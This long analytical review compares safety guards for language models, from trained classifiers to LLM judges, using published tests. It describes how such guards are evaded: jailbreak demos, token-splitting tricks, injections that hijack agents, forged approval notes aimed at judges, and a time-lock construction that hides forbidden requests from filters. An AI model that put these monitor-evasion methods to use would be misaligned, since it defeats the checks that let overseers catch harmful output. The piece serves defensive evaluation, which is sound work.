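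The participants in the first contest never attacked this second system. A public demo in February 2025 came closer to testing the improved method. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post that shares the paper's title, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

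The demo made attacks easier in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged, so a weakness that someone found stayed open for the rest of the demo. Even so, a few hundred people defeated the guard once in a few thousand hours of combined work, and a deployed system faces attackers for much longer than a week.

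### When only the form changes

A classifier can miss a familiar kind of attack because of how it is typed. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An extra space or an odd character can break a familiar token into several fragments that rarely appeared together in training. A reader would hardly notice the change, but it may lower the classifier's score below the threshold.

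Keyword rules also have trouble with disguised spelling, but their failures are easier to predict. Nobody can tell from reading a sentence how much a trained classifier's score will change when one character is altered, but an attacker can measure the change if they can see the scores or run a copy of an openly published guard.

Changes of form can also make classifiers flag harmless text. Shire and Kim wrapped prompts in JSON, the format many tools use for their output, or padded them with surrounding text to imitate a retrieved document. Most of the resulting errors were false alarms, because the classifiers had learned to associate certain surface forms with attacks. A guard that performed well in a chat window may therefore flag harmless text when moved to an agent that reads tool outputs.

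Some guards are much more sensitive than others to the form of their input. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran five guards on the same prompts with seven different instruction templates around them. The accuracy of ShieldGemma 2B, a Google guard, ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard 8B stayed between 85.8% and 86.8%. Developers control the template and attackers normally don't, so this tests sensitivity to form, not resistance to attack. Young's other results make it hard to accept his conclusion that Qwen3Guard's stability shows it has learned what makes content harmful and doesn't just match patterns in prompts.

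### When the attack is of a new kind

A classifier can also fail on an attack with ordinary spelling if nothing in its training data resembled it. Standard tests are bad at revealing this. Researchers usually pool several collections of examples, shuffle them, and set some aside for testing. The test examples then come from the same collections as the training examples, so a classifier can score well by recognizing which collection a text came from.

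The benchmark in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) shows how easily that could happen. It draws on 18 collections with about 105,000 examples. Merging two that overlap leaves 17, of which 11 are entirely malicious or entirely harmless. If every text in one collection is an attack and they all share a format, a model can learn to recognize the format instead of the attacks. The remedy is to train on all but one collection and test on the one left out. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes concurrent research in which ordinary splits inflated the AUC by several points compared with this stricter test. A difference of that size matters because, as the PromptGuard figures show, detection can change a lot when the AUC barely moves.

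Young's main experiment tested finished products for the same weakness. He gave ten publicly available guards 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Most of the new prompts put their requests in a professional setting, such as academic research or a company's security review. Qwen3Guard 8B had the best overall accuracy, 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. All nine guards for which Young lists both figures did worse on the new prompts.

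However, the two sets also differ in their share of harmless prompts, which was about 38% in the public set and 7% in the new one. A guard that rarely flags anything gets nearly all the harmless prompts right, so its accuracy would fall on the new set even if it caught the same share of harmful prompts. The last two columns below correct for this by estimating the share of harmful prompts each guard caught, assuming it did as well on the ten new harmless prompts as on harmless prompts overall.

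| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public (estimate) | Harmful caught, new (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 48% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 33% | 25% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 49% | 23% |
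| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 49% | 19% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |

Llama Guard 3 8B's 26-point fall almost disappears, because it caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set. Qwen3Guard's fall gets slightly larger. The three guards that did best on public attacks all lost around half or more of their detection on new ones, so the problem Young describes is real but concentrated in those guards.

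Young seems wrong to conclude that developers should choose guards mainly by how little their accuracy drops on new attacks. A guard that guessed at random wouldn't drop at all, and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, which dropped least, did little better than guessing. It caught half of the harmful prompts and misjudged a third of the harmless ones. A better criterion would be detection of new attacks at a fixed false-alarm rate, which Young didn't measure. On his figures, the best choice might well be Granite Guardian 3.3 8B, which caught about 44% of the new attacks and judged 88% of harmless prompts correctly.

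The new prompts may also not all have been attacks. In one of Young's published examples, a customer asks for a late refund because a relative has died. Another asks how an organization would detect and limit a disinformation campaign. Young's annotators agreed on the labels, but a guard trained on categories such as violence and self-harm wouldn't be expected to flag the refund request. If many of the 145 prompts were like these, some of the "misses" were correct applications of a different policy. Young also wrote the prompts himself, using framings he expected to work, and the margin of error on a set this small is about 8 points. These problems probably don't explain a drop from 91% to 30%, but the true size of the effect is uncertain.

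Young says his data can't separate two possible causes. The guards may have trained on some of the public prompts, in which case the 91% partly reflects memorization, or they may have learned what public jailbreaks look like. Either explanation fits Qwen3Guard's steady results across templates, since a guard can be unaffected by the template around a prompt and still depend on having seen similar prompts before.

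In one paper's tests, PromptGuard 2 handled explicit jailbreaks much better than injections. The large version caught 97.5% of the explicit jailbreaks in Meta's test, all from collections it hadn't trained on. On AgentDojo, it let through roughly 43% of the injections that would otherwise have worked. An injection can succeed without any of the phrases that mark a jailbreak, and PromptGuard 2 wasn't built to detect injections that lack them.

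Classifiers also have trouble with new subject matter. Shire and Kim tested two designs on prompts from medicine, law, finance and programming, and the designs failed in opposite ways, so a correction that helps one could easily hurt the other.

### A guard that answers the question

Young also found that some guards answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of giving a verdict, a failure that an encoder can't have. Nemotron Safety 8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%. Some of those answers contained the harmful material that the guard should have flagged.

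Young regards this as worse than an ordinary miss because the guard itself produces harmful text. That would be true if the application showed the guard's output to the user, but most applications only look for a label, so how they handle a missing one matters more. An application that treats an unreadable verdict as permission lets the attack through. Blocking by default stops the attack, but it also blocks any harmless prompt that has the same effect on the guard.

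### Retraining and hardened tokenization

Defenders of classifiers reply that both weaknesses are temporary. Developers can add each new attack style to the training data and change how the software splits text into tokens so that small alterations no longer matter.

The evidence for retraining is fairly good. Sharma and colleagues found that detection at a fixed false-alarm rate rose with the amount of training data and generally with the number of ways they transformed it. Their held-out test contained 5,681 attempts built from techniques and transformations absent from the training data, including some designed to get past classifiers. The guarded system refused over 95% of them. No guard in Young's study did nearly as well on unfamiliar attacks.

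The difference in scope probably explains some of this. Anthropic's system had to recognize only one subject, chemical weapons, and information about it remains recognizable in many disguises. Young's guards had to recognize every kind of harm, in requests that sometimes sounded professional. Anthropic's output classifier also had the advantage of examining the model's answer. An unusual question can still produce a familiar answer, and the output classifier did better on the held-out attempts than on the others. However, the people who built the guard also built the test, and they started from techniques they knew. The outsiders in the public demo eventually found an attack that worked.

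Retraining on low-quality attack examples can make a classifier worse. Sharma and colleagues left automatically generated attacks out of the second system's training data because the "harmless" examples that came with them were too close to the forbidden categories. Retraining also helps only after someone has noticed the new attack. Anthropic argues that in practice it could watch for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and update the guard before they succeed. This is plausible, but the demo couldn't test it because the classifiers stayed fixed.

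A larger classifier might also generalize better. Sharma and colleagues found that robustness rose consistently with size, whereas Young found that the smaller versions of Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma beat the larger ones. But Young compared the guards at their default settings, where Llama Guard 3 1B caught more harmful prompts than the 8B version (57.6% against 21.8%) and also flagged far more harmless ones (35.9% against 2.7%). Sharma and colleagues' comparison is more informative because they held the false-alarm rate constant.

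The evidence for hardened tokenization is weaker. Chennabasappa and colleagues say that PromptGuard 2 has a fix for fragmented tokens and manipulated whitespace, but they report no test with and without it. The rise from 21.2% to 97.5% between the two generations could come partly from the fix, the new data, the changed penalty or the narrower task, and the published figures don't separate their effects. Even a perfect fix would only recover the intended spelling, as clean-up does for a keyword rule, so the classifier could still miss an attack in an unfamiliar style.

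## The case for model judges, and how the text they read can sway them

If a customer asks whether they'll get a refund and the shop's assistant replies "Yes", a guard that sees only the reply can't tell that it promises a refund. A model judge can read the question and reply together and compare them with the shop's policy. But the judge is then also reading the customer's words, and the customer can write them to sway its decision.

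### From policy to verdict

The shop's developer could set up a judge like this:

1. The developer writes the policy in plain English, saying that the assistant mustn't lead a customer to expect a refund.
2. Before each reply goes out, the application inserts the conversation into a template below the policy and asks whether the last reply breaks it.
3. The language model writes a verdict, often after a short explanation.
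4. Ordinary code reads the verdict and either sends the reply or blocks it.

The fourth step needs care because language models don't always answer in the form requested. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a guard for policies written by its users. The guard's parser rejects a verdict that names a rule missing from the policy, names the same rule twice or lists the rules out of order. If a system treats a rejected verdict as permission, an attacker only has to confuse the judge into giving a malformed answer, which may be easier than persuading it that the text is safe.

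A judge that answers yes or no has no threshold to adjust, so developers adjust its strictness by changing the wording of the policy. The prompt for Meta's AlignmentCheck includes "When in doubt, assume the action is not misaligned". Without that sentence, the judge would probably catch more attacks and raise more false alarms, but the developer would have to test how many.

### A policy changed this morning

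If the shop lets its assistant promise refunds on orders under £10, the developer adds a sentence to the policy, and the judge can apply it to the next reply. A rule filter would need new patterns that connect refund promises with order amounts, and a classifier would need retraining. Pasting the new policy into a classifier's input may not help. In the *AdaGuard* tests, Qwen3Guard received the policy but still sorted text by its own fixed categories.

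Some developers now train models specifically to read policies. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for this skill, includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which has versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Despite their special training, these models still count as judges here because they receive the policy with each request. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a faster design that stores policies in an editable tree. The model finds the branch that applies to a text, then classifies the text under that branch's policies. It correctly judged whether the text was safe in 93.72% of 7,033 test cases, and the two stages together took 240 milliseconds on average.

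Judges can also compare an agent's action with what the user wanted. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel. The agent picks the wrong tool and sends Daniel $30. The name and amount are correct, so an allowlist that included Daniel would permit the payment. A guard can catch the mistake only if it has the user's request to compare with the payment.

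Having that information doesn't guarantee a good verdict. Across 11 language models, an ordinary judge gave the wrong verdict on 44.3% of the misaligned runs in one benchmark and 32.4% in another. She and her colleagues reduced these errors to 2.1% and 18.7% by splitting the question into three. Their guard asks whether the tool suits the task, whether each value comes from the request or an earlier result, and whether the request was clear enough to have only one reasonable interpretation. On the second benchmark, it also interrupted fewer of the runs that had completed their tasks, 13.0% compared with 31.2%. However, these agents had made honest mistakes, and nobody was trying to deceive the guard.

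### AlignmentCheck on its own

AlignmentCheck uses the same kind of comparison to detect prompt injections. It checks each action in turn, along with the agent's stated reasoning, and returns an observation, reasoning of its own and a true-or-false conclusion. In one recorded run, the user wanted feedback on Dora's and Eve's websites. The judge allowed the agent's visit to Dora's site, then flagged a visit to a third site that the user hadn't mentioned.

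The explanations can reveal problems that don't show in the verdicts. In another example from Chennabasappa and colleagues, an injection had made an agent stop shopping and start listing apartments. Six Llama models all flagged it. Five cited the switch to apartments, but the smallest, with a billion parameters, objected to how the agent had searched for products. That objection would have been wrong on an ordinary shopping task, though the verdict here was right.

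Meta's own benchmark has 600 scenarios on a simulated smartphone, half of them with injections. AlignmentCheck detected over 80% of hijacked runs with a false-alarm rate below 4%, using either Llama 3.3 70B or Llama 4 Maverick without fine-tuning. With Maverick, it detected 83% with a 2.5% false-alarm rate. The smallest Llama models raised many more false alarms.

On AgentDojo, AlignmentCheck with Maverick reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 2.9%, so about one in six of the attacks that would otherwise have worked still succeeded. The share of tasks completed fell from 47.7% to 43.1%, a relative drop of about a tenth. That is larger than a 2.5% false-alarm rate might suggest, perhaps because the judge checks every step and one false alarm stops the run. In both tests, the attacks targeted the agent and were not designed to fool the judge.

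The judge also makes the agent slower. In the run with Dora's website, the judge's two verdicts took 0.86 and 1.49 seconds. Two calls are too few to estimate a typical delay, but at those speeds a twenty-step task would take 17 to 30 seconds longer. Chennabasappa and colleagues recommend full checks for high-security applications, such as agents that handle sensitive data, and are looking into running them only before risky actions.

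### An argument from cryptography

The poor results of the small Llama models suggest that a judge needs to be fairly capable. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, give a theoretical argument that supports this. They consider a filter that checks prompts before they reach the main model. The filter runs significantly faster than the model, can't inspect the model's weights, and has to let nearly all innocent prompts through. Assuming that time-lock puzzles exist, they prove that for some language models no such filter can distinguish attacks from innocent prompts.

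A time-lock puzzle is quick to make and slow to solve. In the best-known version, the solver starts with a number *r* and squares it *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n*. With *r* = 2, *n* = 33 and *t* = 10, the results are 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and 16, so the answer is 16. The puzzle-maker knows that 33 = 3 × 11 and can take a shortcut. They divide 2¹⁰ by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, which leaves a remainder of 4, and calculate 2⁴ = 16. 33 is easy to factor, but no known method for ordinary computers can factor *n* in a reasonable time when its two primes are hundreds of digits long. The puzzle-maker can choose *t* so that the main model has time to do all the squarings and the filter doesn't.

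The proof uses such a puzzle to hide a forbidden request. A program that generates innocent prompts makes many random choices between words. The attacker runs the same program but replaces the random choices with an encrypted request and a puzzle whose solution is the key. Both look random, so the resulting prompt looks like any other innocent prompt. This works only if innocent prompts are varied enough to leave room for the message. The main model works out which choices produced the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and follows it. The filter doesn't have enough time to solve the puzzle and can't tell that the prompt contains a message.

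The theorem supports the general idea that a guard can't reliably catch what it lacks the computing power to understand. A more ordinary example is an attack written in a language that the main model reads well but the guard reads badly. When Meta tested PromptGuard 2 on prompts machine-translated into eight other languages, the small version had an AUC of 0.942 and the large one 0.995. Chennabasappa and colleagues suspect that the small version's base model had seen too little text in other languages.

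But we can infer little about ordinary attacks from the theorem. It proves that a vulnerable model exists, and Ball and colleagues concede that the one they construct behaves in a contrived way, since it looks for puzzles hidden in its prompts. An ordinary jailbreak contains no such puzzle, and a small classifier may recognize it easily. The theorem also gives no estimate of how many real attacks a weak filter would miss and doesn't prove that a stronger filter would catch them. Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses in cryptography that once looked contrived have led to real losses, such as the theft of over $60 million from an Ethereum contract in 2016.

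A second theorem in the same paper poses a harder problem for judges. It covers filters on the model's output and holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. In the theorem's construction, whether an answer is harmful depends on the solution to a puzzle that would take any practical filter far too long to solve. Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters can't make a model safe. That seems right if "safe" means guaranteed against every possible attack, but most developers would settle for a guard that stops nearly all the attacks they face.

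### When the evidence addresses the judge

The coding agent in Meta's example fixed its database query by sending the user's input separately, so that the database couldn't run it as a command. A model judge has no separation that strict. It receives the policy and the text under inspection as one sequence of tokens, and has to infer from formatting and wording which parts to follow and which to assess.

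In the refund chat, a customer could add a sentence aimed at the judge, claiming that staff have already approved the refund. The judge might treat the claim as true and rate the assistant's promise as permissible. This could work without any instruction to the judge, even if the claim had no effect on the assistant.

Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge that an injection could target AlignmentCheck as well as the agent. They reduce the risk by withholding tool outputs from the judge, so it never reads the web page that contains the injection. It does read the agent's reasoning, which is useful because agents often state there that they are following a website's instructions. But an agent that repeats those instructions in its reasoning also passes them to the judge.

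In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested how well current models resist text addressed to them. Subramanian instructed each judge to choose the better of two answers and to ignore any claims about grading, then added a note to the worse answer claiming that someone had verified it, and counted how many of the judge's correct choices the note reversed.

| Judge | Correct choices reversed by the note |
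|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3% |

The larger models nearly always ignored the note. Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1%, apparently because it treated the note as a sign of a bad answer. A developer who uses a small model as a judge to save money could therefore lose most of this resistance. But the note was the same every time, and an attacker who revised it after each failure might do better.

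Judges can also be influenced by text that doesn't mention them. In the same paper, adding false citations changed roughly 30% of every large judge's verdicts, including those of Opus 5.5 with reasoning. Rewriting the better answer in an angry, fearful or sad tone, without changing its content, reversed most verdicts. These judges were comparing the quality of two answers, where tone can matter more than it does for a question like "Does this reply promise a refund?" The effect on guards may therefore be smaller, but telling a guard to ignore claims about grading wouldn't prevent it.

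### The RobustJudge tests

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, ran broader tests with a framework called RobustJudge. It covers 15 attacks, 8 defences and 13 judge models, on tasks that include translation, summarization, programming and mathematics. They had a language model write deliberately poor answers, checked them by hand and then applied the attacks. The judge either scored a single poor answer or compared it with a good one. On translations, the strongest attack, which combined several techniques, succeeded 94.6% of the time when the judge scored a single answer and 51.1% of the time when it compared two.

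Those figures exaggerate the danger to a guard. In the scoring test, an attack succeeds if the judge's score rises at all relative to a separate measure of the answer's quality. Adding an irrelevant instruction to an answer can lower its measured quality, so the attack can count as a success even if the judge ignores the instruction and gives the same score as before. Small changes also count as much as large ones. GPT-5 had an average success rate of 82.8% across seven attacks, but the average change relative to quality was about 1.2 points out of ten, which often wouldn't alter a decision to allow or block. The comparison test also counts mistakes that the judge would have made without an attack.

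The differences between judges are more informative, because all of them were scored the same way. Average attack success against ten models ranged from 62.3% for JudgeLM-13B to 92.1% for gpt-oss-120B. Models trained for judging were no more resistant as a group than general-purpose ones (75.5% against 75.6%), and models trained to reason had no consistent advantage. The 13-billion-parameter version of JudgeLM was more resistant than the 7-billion one, but *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026) reports almost no difference between Gemma models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters (73.8% and 72.3%).

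The wording of the judge's prompt mattered even more. Li and colleagues tried three widely used templates and a fourth that they had optimized for robustness. This is how often one attack led each judge to choose the poor translation:

| Judge | Vanilla | Arena-Hard | Google Vertex | Optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 12.9% | 3.3% | 7.1% | 14.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0% | 39.2% | 27.5% | 2.5% |
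| Mistral-7B | 37.5% | 96.3% | 49.2% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.7% | 0.0% | 73.3% | 1.7% |

Arena-Hard was the best template for Llama and the worst for Mistral, so a template that works well with one judge may not work with another. Li and colleagues' optimized template beat the others for Qwen and Mistral, but OpenChat, the model they used to develop it, did worse with it than with any existing template. This contradicts their claim that it consistently beats the others. They optimized it only on Chinese-to-English translations, which may explain why it didn't help OpenChat across all six language pairs.

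### Which defences helped

The same researchers tested eight defences on translations. About 60% of the attacks succeeded without a defence. The last column shows how well each defence preserved ordinary judging. For the first three defences, which try to detect attacks, it gives the share of harmless answers they accepted. For the others, it shows how closely the judge's scores on harmless answers matched its usual scores.

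| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Ordinary judging preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Ask another language model to look for attacks | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Reject text that a language model finds improbable | 27.7% | 43.3% |
| Apply the same test to short passages | 21.7% | 40.0% |
| Split the text into unusual tokens | 16.8% | 29.7% |
| Mark where the text begins and ends | 61.1% | 93.4% |
| Warn the judge about attacks | 61.8% | 93.0% |
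| Repeat the judge's instructions after the text | 63.8% | 92.2% |
| Use structured formatting with reserved markers | 59.8% | 84.1% |

The first four defences stopped many attacks, but they were too disruptive for most applications. Li and colleagues consider the extra language model the best compromise, yet it rejected a third of the harmless answers. The next three barely affected ordinary judging, but they didn't stop attacks. Structured formatting reduced attacks by about 6 points, measured against its own, slightly higher baseline, and its results varied widely between languages.

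None of the attackers in these tests knew which defence they faced, so even the best results could get worse against someone who did.

### Verdicts that change by themselves

Judges can be inconsistent even when no one is attacking them. When Subramanian showed the same two answers in the opposite order, Haiku 5.5 changed its choice in 29.3% of cases and GPT-5.6 without reasoning in 9.7%. The two judges with reasoning did so in 1.4% to 2.6%. Most guards check one text at a time, so they have no order to swap, but the test shows how much an irrelevant detail can affect a verdict.

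An attacker can exploit this by trying again. Suppose a judge lets through 10% of the versions of an attack because of details that have nothing to do with the policy. If the verdicts are independent, an attacker who tries twenty versions has an 88% chance of getting at least one through. Developers can often configure a model to give the same verdict on the same text every time, but that won't help if the attacker changes a word.

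Judges are also harder to maintain than keyword rules because their verdicts are inconsistent. If a judge blocks a harmless message, adding a sentence to the policy may correct that verdict but change the verdicts on other messages. The developer may also have to run each test conversation several times to see whether the verdict is stable.

### A judge built on the model it protects

The simplest way to add a judge is to send a second request to the model the application already uses. Critics object that text that fools the model once can fool it again. *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (2026), which promotes a rule-based alternative, argues that any language model used as a guard has the same weaknesses as the model it protects. It also claims that the second model doubles the number of tokens and triples the delay, but it gives no measurements for either.

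The objection is too strong if it covers all language models. Subramanian's note reversed 77.3% of one model's correct choices and 0.4% of another's, so two models can have very different weaknesses. The objection is more convincing when the same model is both agent and judge. If the agent misunderstands "request $30" because it confuses two tools, the same model may confuse them again when it checks the action. And if the agent treats an unfamiliar kind of text as an instruction, the judge might do so too.

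Even then, the agent is asked to complete a task, while the judge is asked to look for a violation, and AlignmentCheck's judge doesn't read the web page that misled the agent. An injection that tells an agent to send an email may have no effect on a judge that can't send one. To get past both, an attacker needs text that works on the agent and also makes the resulting action look legitimate to the judge.

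Meta's AgentDojo results don't show how much it matters whether the judge and the agent share a model. The agents ran on older models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, and the judge was Llama 4 Maverick. A fair test would keep the agent and the attacks the same and compare a judge built on the agent's model with an equally capable judge from another developer.

A developer who uses a different model as the judge has to decide whether to trust it. Ball and colleagues, discussing filters as powerful as the models they protect, ask why a developer who trusts such a filter wouldn't use it for the main job as well. One practical answer is that the judge needs less access. The shop's judge can block a reply but can't issue a refund or email a customer, so an attacker who takes control of it gains less than one who controls an agent with those tools.

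### Separate channels, fixed answers and special training

Marking the boundaries of the text had no effect in the RobustJudge tests, but developers can also train a model to treat different parts of its input differently. In *SafePyramid*, gpt-oss-safeguard received its policy through a channel reserved for developers and the conversation through the user's channel. This should make it harder for a customer's message to pass as policy, but it doesn't help the judge decide whether staff really approved a refund, as a customer might claim.

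Another approach is to restrict the answers a judge can give. Subramanian also tested 14 "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any text. Such a model can't produce a conversational reply to the attacker or a verdict that the code can't read. When five of the models received the same 50 questions twice, they gave the same answer at least 96% of the time. But restricting the answers doesn't ensure that the models reach them for the right reasons, since the note to the evaluator reversed between 0% and 49% of their correct choices.

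Special training probably does help with policies that change. A second system called *AdaGuard* (2026), unrelated to the one with the strict parser, is a reasoning judge trained first on examples and then through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The second stage brought most of the improvement on policies that varied from case to case, with the largest gains on malware and disinformation. Those results show that the judge applied policies better, but they don't show whether it resists attempts to influence its verdict.

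The best evidence that training can improve resistance comes from two small models in Subramanian's tests. Kev-4B is a decision model from the same family as Qwen3.5-4B and is the same size. The note reversed 32.2% of Kev's correct choices, compared with 77.3% of Qwen's. Larger versions of Kev were no more resistant when they compared two answers directly, but they improved when they assessed each answer separately against a checklist. The checklist also helped most of the other vulnerable decision models. It made DReX-Max, the only model whose choices the note never reversed, less resistant. A different attack, which imitated a system message, reversed 5.1% of that model's correct verdicts in direct comparisons and 21.7% with the checklist.

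## Which kind holds up best on the same inputs

The classifier PromptGuard 2 caught 97.5% of the jailbreaks in one of Meta's tests, and AlignmentCheck caught 83% of the hijacked agents in another. The two figures aren't comparable, because the tests used different attacks and had different false-alarm rates. Several research groups have run different kinds of guard on the same inputs, but they disagree about which kind did best, largely because they set up their tests differently.

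### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To compare guards fairly, researchers have to give each one the same inputs, and mistakes in doing so are easy to miss. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether translating harmful requests into Chinese would get them past six judges. At first, the attack seemed to succeed 23% to 38% of the time against five general-purpose language models, and only 8% of the time against a newer kind of judge called Jev. But the translating model had silently refused 43% of the requests. Once the researchers filled in the missing translations, the difference disappeared, and the attack succeeded 8% to 14% of the time against every judge.

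The guards should also apply the same policy. Developers can put any policy in a judge's prompt, but Llama Guard 3 was trained to detect particular categories of hazard. An evaluator who tests it on phishing emails is partly measuring how well phishing fits those categories.

False-alarm rates should also match, and using the same threshold for every guard doesn't ensure that. In the same study, PromptGuard 2 scored almost all the injections far below 0.5, the threshold for the other guards, so it would have caught none of them at that setting. The researchers lowered its threshold, and the larger version then caught 64% of the injections with a 5% false-alarm rate.

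Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a failure. Wang and colleagues tested GuardReasoner, a guard trained to reason before it classifies a text, on the inputs and then on the outputs of Llama 3 8B. Attacks succeeded about equally often, 13.5% of the time with the input guard and 14.1% with the output guard. The input guard let through 28.0% of jailbreaks, twice the output guard's 14.1%, but Llama 3 8B refused about half of the ones that the input guard let through.

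### The typed judge

Jev, made by TypeSafe AI, has the same basic design as the decision models in Subramanian's tests, which return a probability for each of a fixed set of answers. The developer writes the questions in advance, and each takes a yes-or-no answer, a choice from up to 255 options, or a rating on a scale of up to ten levels. Li, Huang and colleagues call this a typed judge.

A typed judge doesn't fit neatly into any of the three kinds. Like many trained classifiers, it returns numbers that code can compare with a threshold. But its policy comes from the developer's questions, which the developer can change without retraining, as with a model judge. Unlike a general-purpose language model, it can't explain its answers.

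The study compared Jev with five language models (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and three versions of GLM) and two trained classifiers (Llama Guard 3 and PromptGuard 2). The four tasks were moderating harmful requests, detecting injections in tool outputs, choosing an agent's next action and detecting phishing emails. Most conditions had 100 cases, and the study made 64,478 calls to the guards in total.

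For moderation, each judge answered five questions that TypeSafe recommends. Four ask whether the text involves a jailbreak, a harmful request, medical advice or self-harm, and the fifth asks how severe the harm would be. A probability of 0.70 or more on any of the first four blocks the request. Otherwise, 0.35 or more sends it to a human reviewer, unless the severity score is 2 or more, in which case it is blocked too. The study counts a request as flagged if the guard blocks it or sends it to review. This comparison excludes both trained classifiers because they can't answer the questions.

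### Harmful requests

Most attacks on the moderation task barely worked. Instructions addressed to the judge and excuses for the request got at most 6% of flagged requests past any judge. Forged approvals got none past Jev and up to 9% past GPT-6 Astra. Some of these small effects may be noise, because when the researchers sent the same text again with no attack, Jev changed its decision 1% of the time and the language models changed theirs 5% to 9% of the time.

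One attack, which reworded the request to ask for a general explanation, worked much better. The "still flagged" column estimates the share of all harmful requests that each judge would flag under this attack, assuming it would still miss the ones it missed before.

| Judge | Harmful flagged, no attack | Benign flagged | Flagged requests lost to the attack | Harmful still flagged (estimate) | Median time |
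|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 79% | 27% | 9% | 72% | 0.7 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79% | 15% | 56% | 35% | 4.6 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 17% | 54% | 37% | 3.9 s |
| GLM-5.3 | 88% | 12% | 25% | 66% | 11.1 s |
| GLM-5.2 | 81% | 9% | 28% | 58% | 8.7 s |
| GLM-5.1 | 89% | 12% | 15% | 76% | 23.9 s |

Jev clearly resisted this attack better than the two GPT models. Its advantage over GLM-5.1 is much less clear. The attack made Jev miss a smaller share of the requests it had originally flagged, but GLM-5.1 had flagged more to begin with, so the two flagged about the same number under attack. GLM-5.1 also flagged fewer than half as many benign requests. Jev was over thirty times faster, though, which matters if a user is waiting for every reply.

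Jev's high false-alarm rate may partly explain its robustness. If a guard gives most suspicious texts high scores, an attack has to lower those scores further to get below the threshold. The researchers used the same thresholds for every judge, so the false-alarm rates differed. A fairer test would raise Jev's threshold until Jev flagged about 12% of the benign requests, then repeat the attacks. The benign requests were chosen to resemble harmful ones, so Jev would probably flag less than 27% of ordinary traffic.

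It's also debatable whether letting these requests through was a mistake, since a general explanation of why people do something harmful may do little harm. The researchers measured pass rates but didn't check what a main model would have written in reply, so their results don't show how often an attack would have succeeded.

Jev's reported confidence offers some extra protection. The attack weakened the decision on 19 of the 79 harmful requests that Jev had flagged. Twelve moved from a block to a review, and seven passed. Jev's confidence was low on all seven, so a developer who sent low-confidence verdicts to a human reviewer would have caught them.

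### Phishing emails

The order changed on phishing emails. With no attack, Jev caught 62% of them, about the same as the GPT models (61% and 64%), while the GLM models caught 77% to 81%. All six had false-alarm rates of 1% or less, so differences in threshold explain little of this gap.

Forged verdicts, which claim that an earlier check cleared the email, never worked against Jev on harmful requests. But of the phishing emails Jev had flagged, two versions got 19% and 24% past it, and a combination of forgeries got 29% past. The combination got 28% and 33% past the GPT models but only 8% to 11% past the GLM models. By the same kind of estimate as in the table, the GLM models would still catch roughly 70% of all phishing emails, and Jev and the GPT models about 44%.

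Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that Jev does best when there is one clear thing to look for. A harmful request usually states what the user wants, whereas recognizing phishing depends on the sender, links, urgency and tone together, so a forged verdict could count as one more piece of evidence. But the GPT models, which have a different design, did about as badly as Jev. The judges that caught fewer phishing emails without an attack also missed more of those emails once a forged verdict was added, perhaps because more of their correct decisions were close to the threshold. The researchers tested only one such task, with one collection of English emails, so either explanation could be right.

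Llama Guard 3 did worst, catching 52% of the phishing emails with a 10% false-alarm rate. A false claim about the email's purpose made it miss 62% of the phishing it had flagged, which would lower its catch rate to about 20%. The same claim had no effect on Jev and made the language models miss 0% to 28% of the emails they had flagged.

The claim had the opposite effect on PromptGuard 2: the share of injections it caught rose from 66% to 100%. The researchers suggest that its training on injections leads it to score a text higher when a sentence in the text comments on the text itself. If so, it would probably also flag harmless text that contained such a sentence. A developer therefore can't predict which way an attack will push a guard's score just from knowing that the guard is a trained classifier.

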